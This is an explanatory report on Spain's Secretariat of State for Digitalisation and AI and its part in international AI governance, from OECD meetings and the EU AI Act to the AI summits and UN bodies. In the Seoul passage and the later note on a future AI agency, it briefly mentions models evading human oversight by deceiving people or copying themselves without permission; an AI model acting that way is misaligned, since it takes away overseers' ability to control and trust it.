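# Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI in international AI governance

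## The office and its first international work, 2020–2022

Spain's Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA) handles AI policy in the central government. Its head, the Secretary of State, ranks just below a minister. Pedro Sánchez's government created the office in January 2020 as one of three secretariats of state in a new Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, alongside those for the economy and telecommunications. *Real Decreto 403/2020* (2020), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, contains the ministry's founding rules. At the end of 2023, digital policy got its own ministry, now the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service, and SEDIA moved there. The office has directorates for AI, for data, and for digital services and audiovisual media.

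Carme Artigas was the first Secretary of State. Her term ended on 27 December 2023, the date of the BOE's *Real Decreto 1223/2023* (2023), and by then she also co-chaired a UN advisory body on AI. Mayte Ledo followed her, and María González Veracruz replaced Ledo in September 2024, as the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2024) reported. González Veracruz had been Secretary of State for Telecommunications in the same ministry since October 2022, according to 4YFN's *María González Veracruz*, a speaker biography from a start-up fair.

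The BOE's *Real Decreto 210/2024* (2024) gives SEDIA an explicit mandate to steer Spain's international relations on the digital economy and to represent the country in regional and global forums, with a special focus on Ibero-America. SEDIA can therefore speak for Spain on AI, but it must carry out this mandate together with the foreign ministry, which keeps its own powers.

The more prominent occasions often go to people above the Secretary of State. The minister, Óscar López, made a three-day official visit to Mexico in September 2026 to widen cooperation on AI, according to Sociedad Noticias' *Óscar López llega a México para ampliar cooperación en inteligencia artificial* (2026). Sánchez addresses some international meetings himself, and ambassadors sit in the organisations all year round. Other departments also have their own channels. For example, the 2020 decree gave the Treasury Spain's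 seat in the G20 finance track.

### The rules already on the table

Most of the international texts on AI that SEDIA dealt with in its first years were non-binding commitments. The oldest are the AI Principles, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019 and revised in May 2024. Governments that sign up agree that AI should benefit people, respect human rights and democratic values, and be transparent, secure and accountable. The Principles are an OECD "Recommendation", which the organisation defines as a political commitment without legal force that signatories should do their best to carry out.

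In November 2021, UNESCO adopted a broader text, the *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022). It covers the whole life of an AI system, from research to dismantling, and sets out eleven policy areas, including data, gender, the environment and health. It also calls for ethical impact assessments. Member states are to apply it voluntarily ("de manera voluntaria").

The EU AI Act is the only one of the three texts that is legally binding, but in 2022 it was still a proposal, and the EU adopted it in 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, and it imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. It bans a few uses and allows "high-risk" systems, those that can affect safety, health or fundamental rights, only if they meet set requirements.

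Spain launched a regulatory sandbox in June 2022, while the EU AI Act was still a draft. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which organisations test AI systems against legal requirements with guidance from the authority.

### The Charter of Digital Rights

SEDIA also had a Spanish text to bring to international meetings, the Charter of Digital Rights, which the government adopted in July 2021. The charter sets out the rights people should have online and when algorithms make decisions about them. SEDIA had circulated the draft that January and asked several bodies for an opinion, including the national bioethics committee, the Comité de Bioética de España (2021). A group of experts worked on the text, and two public consultations brought in more than 250 contributions, according to the Spanish Government's *The Government adopts the Charter of Digital Rights* (2021).

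Much of the Charter restates familiar rights for digital settings, including data protection, pseudonymity, internet access and the right to switch off after work. The newer parts concern AI and neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity. AI must be centred on people and their dignity, and its development must respect the right to non-discrimination. Users of neurotechnology should keep control over their identity, and their brain data should stay confidential. The chapter on work includes impact assessments for algorithms and a line on creating good conditions for sandboxes.

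The Charter is not enforceable, and the government described it as a frame of reference "without normative character" to guide later laws and policies. España Digital's *Protection of Digital Rights*, a government page about the Charter, lists, among other aims, leading a global process towards a "humanist" digitalisation.

SEDIA first tried this at the OECD. During 2022 the Spanish government and the OECD co-hosted three workshops on rights in the digital age. The first, in Paris on 12 April, compared how different countries protect rights online, with Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Commission and UNESCO among the main participants. An online session on 28 June covered freedom of expression and privacy, and another on 18 October covered emerging technologies and the gaps they create in existing law. Spain hosted the OECD's ministers in December, and the Ministry of Economic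 Affairs and Digital Transformation also credited the Charter for this, calling it a "determining factor" in the choice of Spain in its press note *More than 500 accredited people from 50 countries* (2022). The OECD's two main texts from the meeting give no reason for the choice.

Spanish officials were still using the Charter this way years later. In September 2025 the government promoted an alliance with Latin America to spread and protect digital rights, and the announcement, La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain promotes an alliance with Latin America* (2025), again pointed to the 2021 text. (La Moncloa is the prime minister's office.)

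### The Gran Canaria ministerial

The OECD's ministerial meeting on the digital economy in Gran Canaria, from 13 to 15 December 2022, was the first in Europe, following meetings in Canada in 1998, South Korea in 2008 and Mexico in 2016. The OECD organised it with the government of the Canary Islands and the Spanish ministry, which acted through SEDIA, according to La Moncloa's *Spain welcomes 50 ministerial delegations to define the future* (2022).

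Despite that title, the ministry said in a note of 1 December that it expected only about 20 of some 50 delegations to bring a minister, and another 20 to bring a secretary of state or deputy minister. All 38 OECD members and the EU took part, along with Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Dominican Republic, Egypt, Peru, Romania and, by video, Ukraine. The Council of Europe, UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency sent observers. The Spanish side's list of companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Telefónica.

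Nadia Calviño, first vice-president and minister for the economy and digitalisation, chaired the meeting, with Denmark, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States as vice-chairs. Calviño gave the keynote on digital rights, and Sánchez sent opening remarks by video. Artigas opened the day for business, unions and civil society on 13 December, and the OECD's *Ministerial Programme* (2022) lists her on the first panel the next morning beside officials from the vice-chair countries. At the close, Artigas presented the OECD's *Chair's summary* (2022), the record of the discussions that Calviño issued under her own responsibility.

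Before the meeting, Artigas said she wanted ministers to adopt a declaration on how to move forward and to establish "an international consensus on digital rights in society". Manuel Escudero, Spain's ambassador to the OECD, hoped for a change of tone, from a defensive agenda of network security and misinformation to a positive one about what the internet and AI make possible. The results on tone were mixed at best, as the four new Recommendations launched at the meeting were all about digital security. Ministers also adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies, which had taken two years to negotiate and was probably the most concrete result of the three days.

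Artigas was referring to the other declaration, the OECD's *Declaration on a Trusted, Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future* (2022). All 38 OECD members, the EU, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania adopted it. Like other outcome documents of OECD ministerial meetings, it sets general goals and creates no legal duties. In its few passages on AI, the signatories commit to "trustworthy, secure, responsible and sustainable use" of AI and other emerging technologies. They also ask the OECD to help countries benefit from AI as a general-purpose technology, to support workable frameworks for governing it, and to supply evidence, foresight and monitoring of AI incidents.

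They commit to a "human-centric and rights-oriented digital transformation" and to the enjoyment of human rights offline and online. They ask the OECD only to share knowledge, analyse policy and give guidance, so that countries come closer to a common understanding of how rights apply online.

The discussions went further than the declaration, at least on AI. The panel on the OECD AI Principles discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Speakers observed that existing AI rules had been written for systems with one specific purpose in one setting, and that general-purpose systems might need new frameworks. They also thought that a fairly small share of AI applications created the risks to safety and fundamental rights, and they wanted ways of managing those risks that would work across borders. In a separate workshop on rights, participants discussed whether algorithmic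 discrimination and neurotechnology called for new laws or only better use of existing ones. They agreed that the OECD was well placed to champion the subject and might consider policy recommendations.

### The Global Forum on Technology

On the last day Artigas helped announce a new body, the OECD Global Forum on Technology. She shared the stage with Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Susannah Storey for the United Kingdom and Nathaniel Fick for the United States. The United States and the United Kingdom had proposed the forum in September 2022, and Spain joined them in time for the meeting it was chairing, as the ministry explained in *Spain joins the United States and the United Kingdom* (2022).

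The forum brings together governments, companies, unions, academics and civil society from OECD member and non-member countries to discuss new technologies before they are widespread. It was planned to have two levels, one for experts and one for ministers, who would meet every two years. It makes no rules, but its discussions can inform OECD standards.

In the English version of her remarks in La Moncloa's *Spain teams up with the US and the UK* (2022), Artigas said, "The world needs this Forum," because no international organisation yet considered what happens when certain emerging technologies spread through a whole society. That may have been fair for quantum computing or synthetic biology, but it was not for AI. UNESCO's Recommendation, by then a year old, deals with exactly that, and the OECD had its own working party on AI governance. The organisers claimed less than Artigas did. The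 announcement, on the page for the OECD's *Declaration on a Trusted, Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future*, describes the forum's job as responding to "gaps in existing fora".

The forum has since worked mostly in those gaps. Its first event, on 6 June 2023 in Paris, drew over 300 participants from more than 50 countries, according to the OECD's *GFTech brochure*. The UK Government said it would take "a driving seat" there. IBTimes UK's *OECD Ministerial Council Meeting plans to tackle the world's most pressing challenges* reported that participants discussed how to develop technology responsibly and with respect for rights, how emerging technologies can make societies more resilient, and how policy can deal with digital divides. The forum chose to concentrate on quantum technologies, synthetic biology, and immersive technologies such as virtual reality. It held a one-day event on biotechnology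 in April 2024 and a two-day meeting that September, the OECD's *The human future* (2024), on health, learning and immersive spaces.

AI is not among the three, and the forum's events treat it as background to other technologies. The OECD does its main work on AI elsewhere. At its ministerial council in June 2026, for instance, the OECD (2026) presented a policy toolkit and a reporting framework for AI governance at a side event dedicated to them. The forum Spain helped to launch has therefore contributed little to AI governance so far.

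### How far Spain led on digital rights

In its note of 1 December 2022, the ministry wrote that Spain had "led the consensus within the OECD" on the need to work on digital rights. The timing is awkward because ministers had not yet met, but the claim has some basis. Spain co-hosted the three workshops and chaired the ministerial. It also helped to pay for the work. *Putting people first in digital transformation* (Beauvais, Bianco and colleagues, 2022), the OECD's background paper for the rights sessions, acknowledges the Spanish government's generous support for the meeting and related work. The declaration also uses the phrase "rights-oriented" throughout.

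The word "consensus" is harder to defend, because Beauvais and colleagues describe governments taking different approaches. Some deal with single rights, such as data protection or internet access, while others launch broad initiatives. Governments also differ on whether to explore new rights for the age of algorithms or only protect the same rights online as offline. Spain's Charter is one of three broad initiatives in the paper, alongside the EU's proposed declaration on digital rights and a bill that Korea was planning. The chair's summary has a similar list, with Portugal's charter added. Calviño issued that summary, so it was the OECD document most likely to give Spain special credit, but it does so only in reporting her own speech.

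The Charter does not appear in the declaration, and neither does the term "digital rights". Its central idea, that people have the same rights online as offline, dates back to at least 2012, when the UN Human Rights Council affirmed it. Telefónica, a Spanish company that took part in the meeting, says in *What is the OECD´s new commitment to the digital economy?* that the ministerial confirmed Spain's Charter as "a global reference framework", but neither OECD text supports this.

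Spain can probably be credited with pushing human rights in the digital age up the OECD's agenda for a year by providing staff, money and a venue. The published texts do not show whether its negotiators also wrote the language on rights. Artigas wanted more than a declaration. At the launch of the technology forum, she spoke of a future OECD Recommendation on the subject, which would have put it on the same footing as the AI Principles. The OECD returned to the subject in June 2024, but *Shaping a rights-oriented digital transformation* (2024) is a research paper and does not commit any government to anything.

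## The EU presidency, the first AI summits and the UN advisory body, 2023–2024

Spain had a bigger chance to influence AI rules from July to December 2023, when it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, where member states' governments negotiate laws. The AI Act was then in its final talks. In October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with Carme Artigas, the head of SEDIA, as one of its two chairs. Days later Spain took part in the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. For about two months, Artigas was brokering the AI Act while co-chairing the UN body.

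### What the AI Act did for Spain abroad

The country that holds the EU presidency chairs the governments' meetings, looks for compromises and negotiates with the European Parliament on their behalf. Artigas led this work on the AI Act, according to Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024), which calls the Secretary of State "AI minister". The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Spain can take credit for helping to close the deal, but less for the design of the law, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

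The government also wanted the law to have influence outside Europe. When it hosted the EU's digital ministers in León in October 2023, it hoped to make European regulation "a global reference", according to *European Ministers of Telecommunications and Digital Affairs will meet in León* (2023), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. In November, Artigas chaired a session in Madrid on a declaration on aligning AI rules that twelve European and Latin American states signed, according to La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023).

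At an industry event in Santander in September 2024, Artigas claimed that more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, had followed the path the EU had marked out with the AI Act, according to Newsbook's *Hay que garantizar que los beneficios de la IA impacten* (2024). The United States is a poor example, because it had no comparable federal law and two months later Artigas accused it of promoting the case against the Act.

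Spanish officials had first-hand experience to offer because they had just negotiated the AI Act, the first binding law of its kind. It is less clear that the Act won Artigas the UN post. The biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* covers Spain's national AI strategy, the Charter of Digital Rights and Artigas's work representing Spain at the OECD and the G20, but doesn't mention the AI Act.

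### Bletchley Park

The British government called the summit of 1–2 November 2023 to discuss "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Spain and 27 other countries, including China and the United States, joined the EU in agreeing a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

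Their promises were more modest. The signatories "resolve" to cooperate through existing forums, intensify their work on frontier risks, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, continue a global dialogue and meet again in 2024. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and write national policies to match, which may differ between countries. They hold that developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourage them to be open about their plans. The declaration has no risk thresholds, compulsory tests or penalties.

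Spain could easily sign the Bletchley Declaration while negotiating the AI Act, because the declaration allows countries to classify risks according to their own circumstances and legal frameworks, and the Act is built on such a classification. Under the declaration, countries should also consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which was closer to the British position at the time.

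No reliable source names the person who represented Spain at the summit. The declaration and the UK government's list of confirmed guests, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), list only countries. In January 2024 a British minister, Saqib Bhatti, answered a parliamentary question about the names by promising a more detailed list "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024). Artigas and Calviño, the Spanish minister, would both have been natural choices, so Spain's signature is not good evidence of SEDIA's role.

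The first day consisted of eight roundtables, none with a Spanish chair. Two of the chairs, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Marietje Schaake of Stanford, also sat on the UN body with Artigas. The roundtable on national policy came closest to Spain's argument. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its participants thought that regulation and innovation had to go together and that "regulation can drive innovation", citing product safety laws and sandboxes as examples. Spain had launched its AI sandbox the year before, but the summary does not attribute the idea to any country, so it is not evidence that the Spanish programme influenced the discussion.

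On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met ten technology companies to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU and ten countries, including France, Germany and Italy but not Spain.

### Seoul

The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session of the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Spain had a part in the leaders' text only through the EU. The *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals and calls for national rules that can work together. It supports the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test and study advanced models. In an annex, the leaders say they intend to share research, evaluations and information about models, and to develop an international network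 for this work.

The leaders also welcomed that month's revision of the OECD AI Principles, which apply to Spain as an OECD member, and looked forward to the UN advisory body's final report. Spain's former Secretary of State was leading work on that report, though Spain had not signed the leaders' declaration in its own name.

Spain did sign the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) the next day, with 26 other countries and the EU. The statement is the more specific of the two Seoul documents and describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might give non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds at which such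 risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". This is a generous description, since the statement says only that ministers "plan to collaborate" and have "the ambition of developing proposals". China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, attended in Seoul but is not listed as a signatory.

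The rest of the statement covers access to AI resources for small firms and universities, energy use, training, and help for developing countries. Ministers also wanted AI development and safety testing to take account of different languages and cultures, which was a Spanish priority too. The same month José Luis Escrivá, who had become digital minister, was in the United States promoting ALIA, a government-backed family of language models that would be trained with more Spanish and co-official languages than existing models. Mayte Ledo, by then Secretary of State, joined his meetings with American technology companies, according to *Escrivá advocates for a transparent and open AI* (2024), published by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. The Seoul texts do not credit Spain with the wording on linguistic diversity or name the person who signed for Spain.

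### The UN advisory body

Guterres had first proposed the advisory body in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation. It was asked to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations, but had no power to negotiate or adopt rules. Artigas co-chaired it with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The UN's list has 39 names, including its own technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Some members, such as the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, worked for governments, and others worked for companies, including Microsoft, Sony and OpenAI. Many of the rest were academics, including a second member from a Spanish institution, Maria Vanina Martinez Posse of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.

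The body published an interim report on 21 December 2023. The same day four of its members set out the main ideas in an essay. Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues, in *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, argued that only the UN had the "inclusive legitimacy" to organise a global response, because a few companies and governments had dominated the discussion so far. They proposed five principles:

1. Solutions should fit the risks in different parts of the world, and policymakers should also count the harm of failing to use AI where it would help.
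2. Governments should govern AI in the public interest, with attention to equity, sustainability and competitive markets.
3. Regions should harmonise the rules they are developing.
4. AI governance should go together with protection for privacy, personal data and people's control over their own lives.
5. The UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, should be the foundation.

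The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI then spent the first half of 2024 consulting. They held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions and surveyed about 350 experts on AI risks. They met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. Their final report, *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la Humanidad* (2024), followed in September. It represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

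The UN advisory body's members mainly complained that most of the world had no part in the existing arrangements. They looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI Principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Only the seven G7 countries had joined all of them. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Spain had joined some but not all, as it belongs to the OECD and signed at both summits but is not in the G7.

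The report makes seven recommendations:

1. **A scientific panel.** Independent experts, serving in a personal capacity, would publish a yearly report on what AI can do, its risks and what remains uncertain. They would add quarterly digests on AI and development, and special reports when new dangers appeared. One model was the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.
2. **A policy dialogue.** Governments and other interested parties would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings to compare rules, discuss the panel's findings and report serious AI incidents voluntarily. The members also suggested drawing on existing events, such as UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which met in Slovenia in February 2024.
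3. **A standards exchange.** Standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps. The members observed that terms as common as "fairness" and "safety" had no agreed definition.
4. **A capacity network.** Training centres linked to the UN would teach officials and give researchers access to expertise, computing power and data. They would also offer controlled environments for testing AI solutions.
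5. **A global fund.** Public and private donors would pay for shared computing, data and testing tools in countries that cannot afford them. None of the world's 100 largest high-performance computing clusters capable of training big AI models was in a developing country.
6. **A data framework.** A body such as the UN's commission on trade law would start work on common principles for training data, covering where data comes from and how people may share or trade it. The framework would create no new rights over data.
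7. **An AI office.** A small team in the UN Secretariat would report to the Secretary-General, support the other six proposals and coordinate the UN's own agencies.

The first two recommendations have had the most visible follow-up, as the UN later created both a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The fourth slightly resembles Spanish policy because it includes test environments, but those would help researchers and social entrepreneurs develop useful applications, whereas Spain's sandbox is about compliance with the law. The recommendation does not mention Spain.

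### Why there was no international AI agency

The members considered recommending an international agency for AI but decided against it for the time being ("por el momento"). They cited the practical difficulty of building large international institutions and preferred a light network coordinated by a small office. If the risks became more serious, they wrote, AI might need a body with the authority to make and enforce rules and verify compliance.

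The final report was more cautious than the December essay, in which Bremmer and colleagues wanted the international community to develop a capacity to monitor incidents, respond to them and facilitate "accountability and even enforcement action". In the report, countries share information about incidents voluntarily, and enforcement is only a possibility for the future.

Artigas gave a different reason at a business conference in New York in November 2024. She argued that the world already had many of the treaties and organisations it needed, such as the Geneva Convention for war and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property, and that a new agency would mean a huge reorganisation (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international agency*).

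The practical argument is stronger. An existing treaty may well apply to AI, but someone still has to work out how. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that no UN body dealt with the whole subject, though many dealt with parts of it. Artigas's examples also leave out the dangers that ministers had described in Seoul. Neither the Geneva Convention nor an intellectual property office has a procedure for a commercial model that evades human control.

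### How much credit belongs to SEDIA

Artigas left SEDIA six days after the interim report came out but remained co-chair of the UN advisory body. SEDIA's head helped lead the body's work for about its first two months. The 2024 consultations, the seven recommendations and the decision against an agency all came after Artigas left government.

Even in the first two months, Artigas's work on the UN body was not strictly SEDIA's. All members took part in a personal capacity, so Artigas did not speak for Spain, nor did Manyika speak for Google. Outsiders could easily miss this distinction. Project Syndicate's author page for the December essay, *Carme Artigas*, introduces her as Secretary of State, whereas the essay itself describes all four writers only as members of the UN body's executive committee.

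The Spanish government stayed in contact with Artigas after she changed jobs. Pedro Sánchez met her to hear about the body's progress, then posted a message in favour of "humanist" AI governance, according to El Cronista's *Pedro Sánchez apuesta por una inteligencia artificial humanista que defienda los derechos*. The meeting shows interest, and probably good access, but it does not make the body's report Spanish policy. SEDIA can fairly say that its first head was prominent enough for the UN to choose, but it cannot fairly count the body's recommendations among its own results.

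### Calviño, Artigas and the critics

Calviño had made the government's case for global cooperation at a conference in Brussels the week after Bletchley. Calviño said national rules would not be enough because the technological race was taking place in the private sector and among the superpowers, and that governments had to find ways to get "all major world powers" in AI to cooperate. ANSA, the Italian news agency, reported that Calviño drew a parallel with the nuclear challenge but did not quote the comparison, so its report is not enough to conclude that Calviño wanted an AI version of the UN's nuclear watchdog. The UN advisory body later used the same history as a guide to what AI might one day require, pointing out that ever more powerful weapons had led to regimes limiting their spread.

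Artigas was mainly concerned with the countries that had no voice in governing AI, whereas Calviño focused mainly on the powers that build it. In an interview with UN News at the end of 2023, *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI*, Artigas called proposals to pause AI research "a little bit naive" and wanted to accelerate innovation so that researchers could find solutions. Artigas thought the real existential risk was that "we all become mad, because we cannot believe what we are seeing", rather than killer robots.

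Artigas's remarks in the interview differ from the texts that Spain signed. At Bletchley, and in more detail at Seoul, governments took seriously the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. Artigas was speaking as a UN co-chair who was leaving government, and the interview does not show what Spain's negotiators thought. But her remarks fit the Spanish record up to then, in which rights and trust came up far more often than catastrophic risk.

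At a forum for European start-ups in November 2024, Artigas called it an "absolute lie" that the AI Act was killing innovation, and said the United States was promoting this story to discourage investment in Europe and make its start-ups cheaper to buy. Artigas argued that a clear law would reassure citizens and lead more people to use AI. Lucilla Sioli, head of the European Commission's AI Office, made a similar argument about trust. Sioli added that the law affected few companies and mainly required them to document their work, which any serious developer of a high-risk system would do anyway. Only 8% of EU companies had used AI in 2023.

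The critics Science|Business quoted were more moderate than the story Artigas was attacking. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had praised the Act's ambitions in a report on EU competitiveness but warned that it overlapped with the EU's data protection law. He feared that uncertainty about the rules could shut European companies out of early AI innovations and burden researchers. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, agreed with Artigas that American companies gained from the story, but he saw a "kernel of truth" in it and worried about real damage to parts of the field. Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network thought Europe should have fixed its financing for innovation first.

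Artigas was probably right that American firms had an interest in the argument, but that does not make it false. Calling it a lie also does not answer Draghi's concern that companies hold back when they do not know how two laws fit together. But the critics had little evidence of harm. None of the Act's obligations applied yet, and the first, the bans, would start only in February 2025. Parsons did not blame regulation for the companies leaving London and Paris for San Francisco almost every week. Parsons said they went for capital, customers and talent, and that it remained to be seen whether the Act would hurt innovation.

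## The UN panel, the Valencia laboratory and the later summits, 2025–2026

The AI Action Summit, which France organised with India in Paris in February 2025, gave less attention to severe risks than the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Sixty-two states, the EU and the African Union signed the final declaration, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Spain and China were among the signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

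The declaration's six priorities include narrower digital divides, trustworthy AI, open markets, good jobs and lower environmental costs. This agenda suited Spain's emphasis on rights and inclusion. But the priorities omit the severe-risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul, including Spain's, had hoped to propose by then. Some researchers and campaigners complained that the organisers had pushed safety aside, while others were glad to see bias and energy use discussed at last.

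India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres returned from it and reported "real excitement" among leaders about a new UN panel of AI scientists (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Spain had much more to do with that panel than with either summit declaration, because its ambassador had helped write the panel's rules.

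### Eight months of drafting

UN members had promised the panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance in September 2024, as part of a set of commitments on technology called the Global Digital Compact. Both ideas matched recommendations of the UN advisory body, but the Compact left open how they would work. In November the president of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to settle this as co-facilitators (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). Co-facilitators chair the talks and draft the text, which must be acceptable to 193 governments.

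After two rounds of consultation, the ambassadors published an outline, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), on 28 February. A full "zero draft" followed on 19 March. It proposed a panel with 20 experts in charge and another 40 as advisers, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The first revision, on 15 May, replaced this with a single panel of 40, which an independent committee would appoint. Governments would elect half of the committee and the Secretary-General would choose the other half, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The second revision, on 4 June, dropped the committee. From then on, the Secretary-General would propose 40 names and the General Assembly would appoint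 them.

In their letter with the June draft, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that they had used governments' own edits and added "bridging proposals" where governments disagreed. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, still could not support the draft and wanted more help for poorer countries, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) by Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights online.

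The third revision, on 24 June, moved towards the G77's position. The previous draft had listed "capacity gaps" as a topic for the dialogue without elaborating, and the new one added training, access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries. The bloc joined the consensus in August. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) thanked the two ambassadors for their "steady guidance". The drafts show the chairs' work more clearly than these thanks, which are customary among diplomats.

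On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández sent out a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text is accepted unless a delegation objects by a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next day. A delegation probably objected, because the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), of 19 August, came with a fifth revision in a file dated 1 August. The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August, as resolution 79/325.

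The biggest late change concerned what should follow the dialogue. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the third revision included a contentious plan for a separate resolution on AI governance before the UN reviews the Compact in 2027. The fourth revision reduced this to a declaration, and the final text asks only for consultations to reach "common understandings" on priorities. Governments also regained some influence over the panel. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to their nominees, a phrase the fourth revision had dropped.

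### Keeping military AI out

The drafts dealt with military AI in steps.

| Text | Treatment of military AI |
|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | No mention |
| UN second revision, 4 June | Describes the Global Digital Compact as a text about "the non-military domain" |
| UN third revision, 24 June | The resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI |
| UN fourth revision, 17 July | The work of the panel and the dialogue is also "limited to the non-military domain" |
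| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Keeps the July limit |

In June, the reference to non-military matters only described an earlier agreement, though Global Partners Digital already read it as a limit on the new bodies. The third revision made the resolution's own scope explicit, but a resolution that "focuses on" civilian AI might still have allowed the panel to examine an occasional military question, which the July wording ruled out.

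This was more a concession to governments that wanted the new bodies kept away from their armed forces than a compromise between two positions. The drafts do not name those governments. The concession probably made it easier to adopt the text without a vote, since no military power had to fear an inspection by scientists. It also had a drawback, which Global Partners Digital pointed out at the time. The resolution has no rule for the many "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military applications. For example, both a railway station and an army can use software that recognises faces in a crowd.

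Spain addresses military AI in other forums. In September 2025 it was one of 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to Bruun and colleagues. In 2026 the Spanish city of A Coruña hosted the third summit on responsible military AI, in a series that the Netherlands started (Just Security, 2026).

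### Whose negotiation it was

The two ambassadors signed the letters to delegations. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), by Spain's Foreign Ministry, credits their leadership with the consensus and does not mention SEDIA. María González Veracruz, the Secretary of State, later said that "we" had been key ("hemos sido clave") to creating both bodies, in *Encuentro de coordinación con la responsable del Laboratorio de Gobernanza* (2026), by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

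That is fair if "we" means Spain. SEDIA may well have advised the ambassador, since it shares responsibility for digital diplomacy with the foreign ministry, but neither the letters nor the ministry's account describes SEDIA as taking part in the drafting. Its documented role in this period is in the Valencia laboratory, which Spain paid for.

Before resolution 79/325, the General Assembly had already adopted resolution 78/265 by consensus on 21 March 2024. The United States led that earlier text, on safe and trustworthy AI, and the preamble to 79/325 recalls it. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) nevertheless calls 79/325 "the first collective attempt" to bring AI governance into the UN's universal forum. Spain and Costa Rica can claim the first consensus resolution to set up standing bodies for AI, but governments had decided in the Compact to create those bodies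 before the two ambassadors started work.

### What the two bodies can do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for a balance of regions, disciplines and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country.

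The Panel's main job is to write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter briefs when it sees fit. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments that a safeguard works badly but cannot tell them to pass a law. The Panel summarises existing research and does none of its own. The February outline had been more ambitious and included early warnings about fast-moving technologies and targeted research on gaps in countries' capacities.

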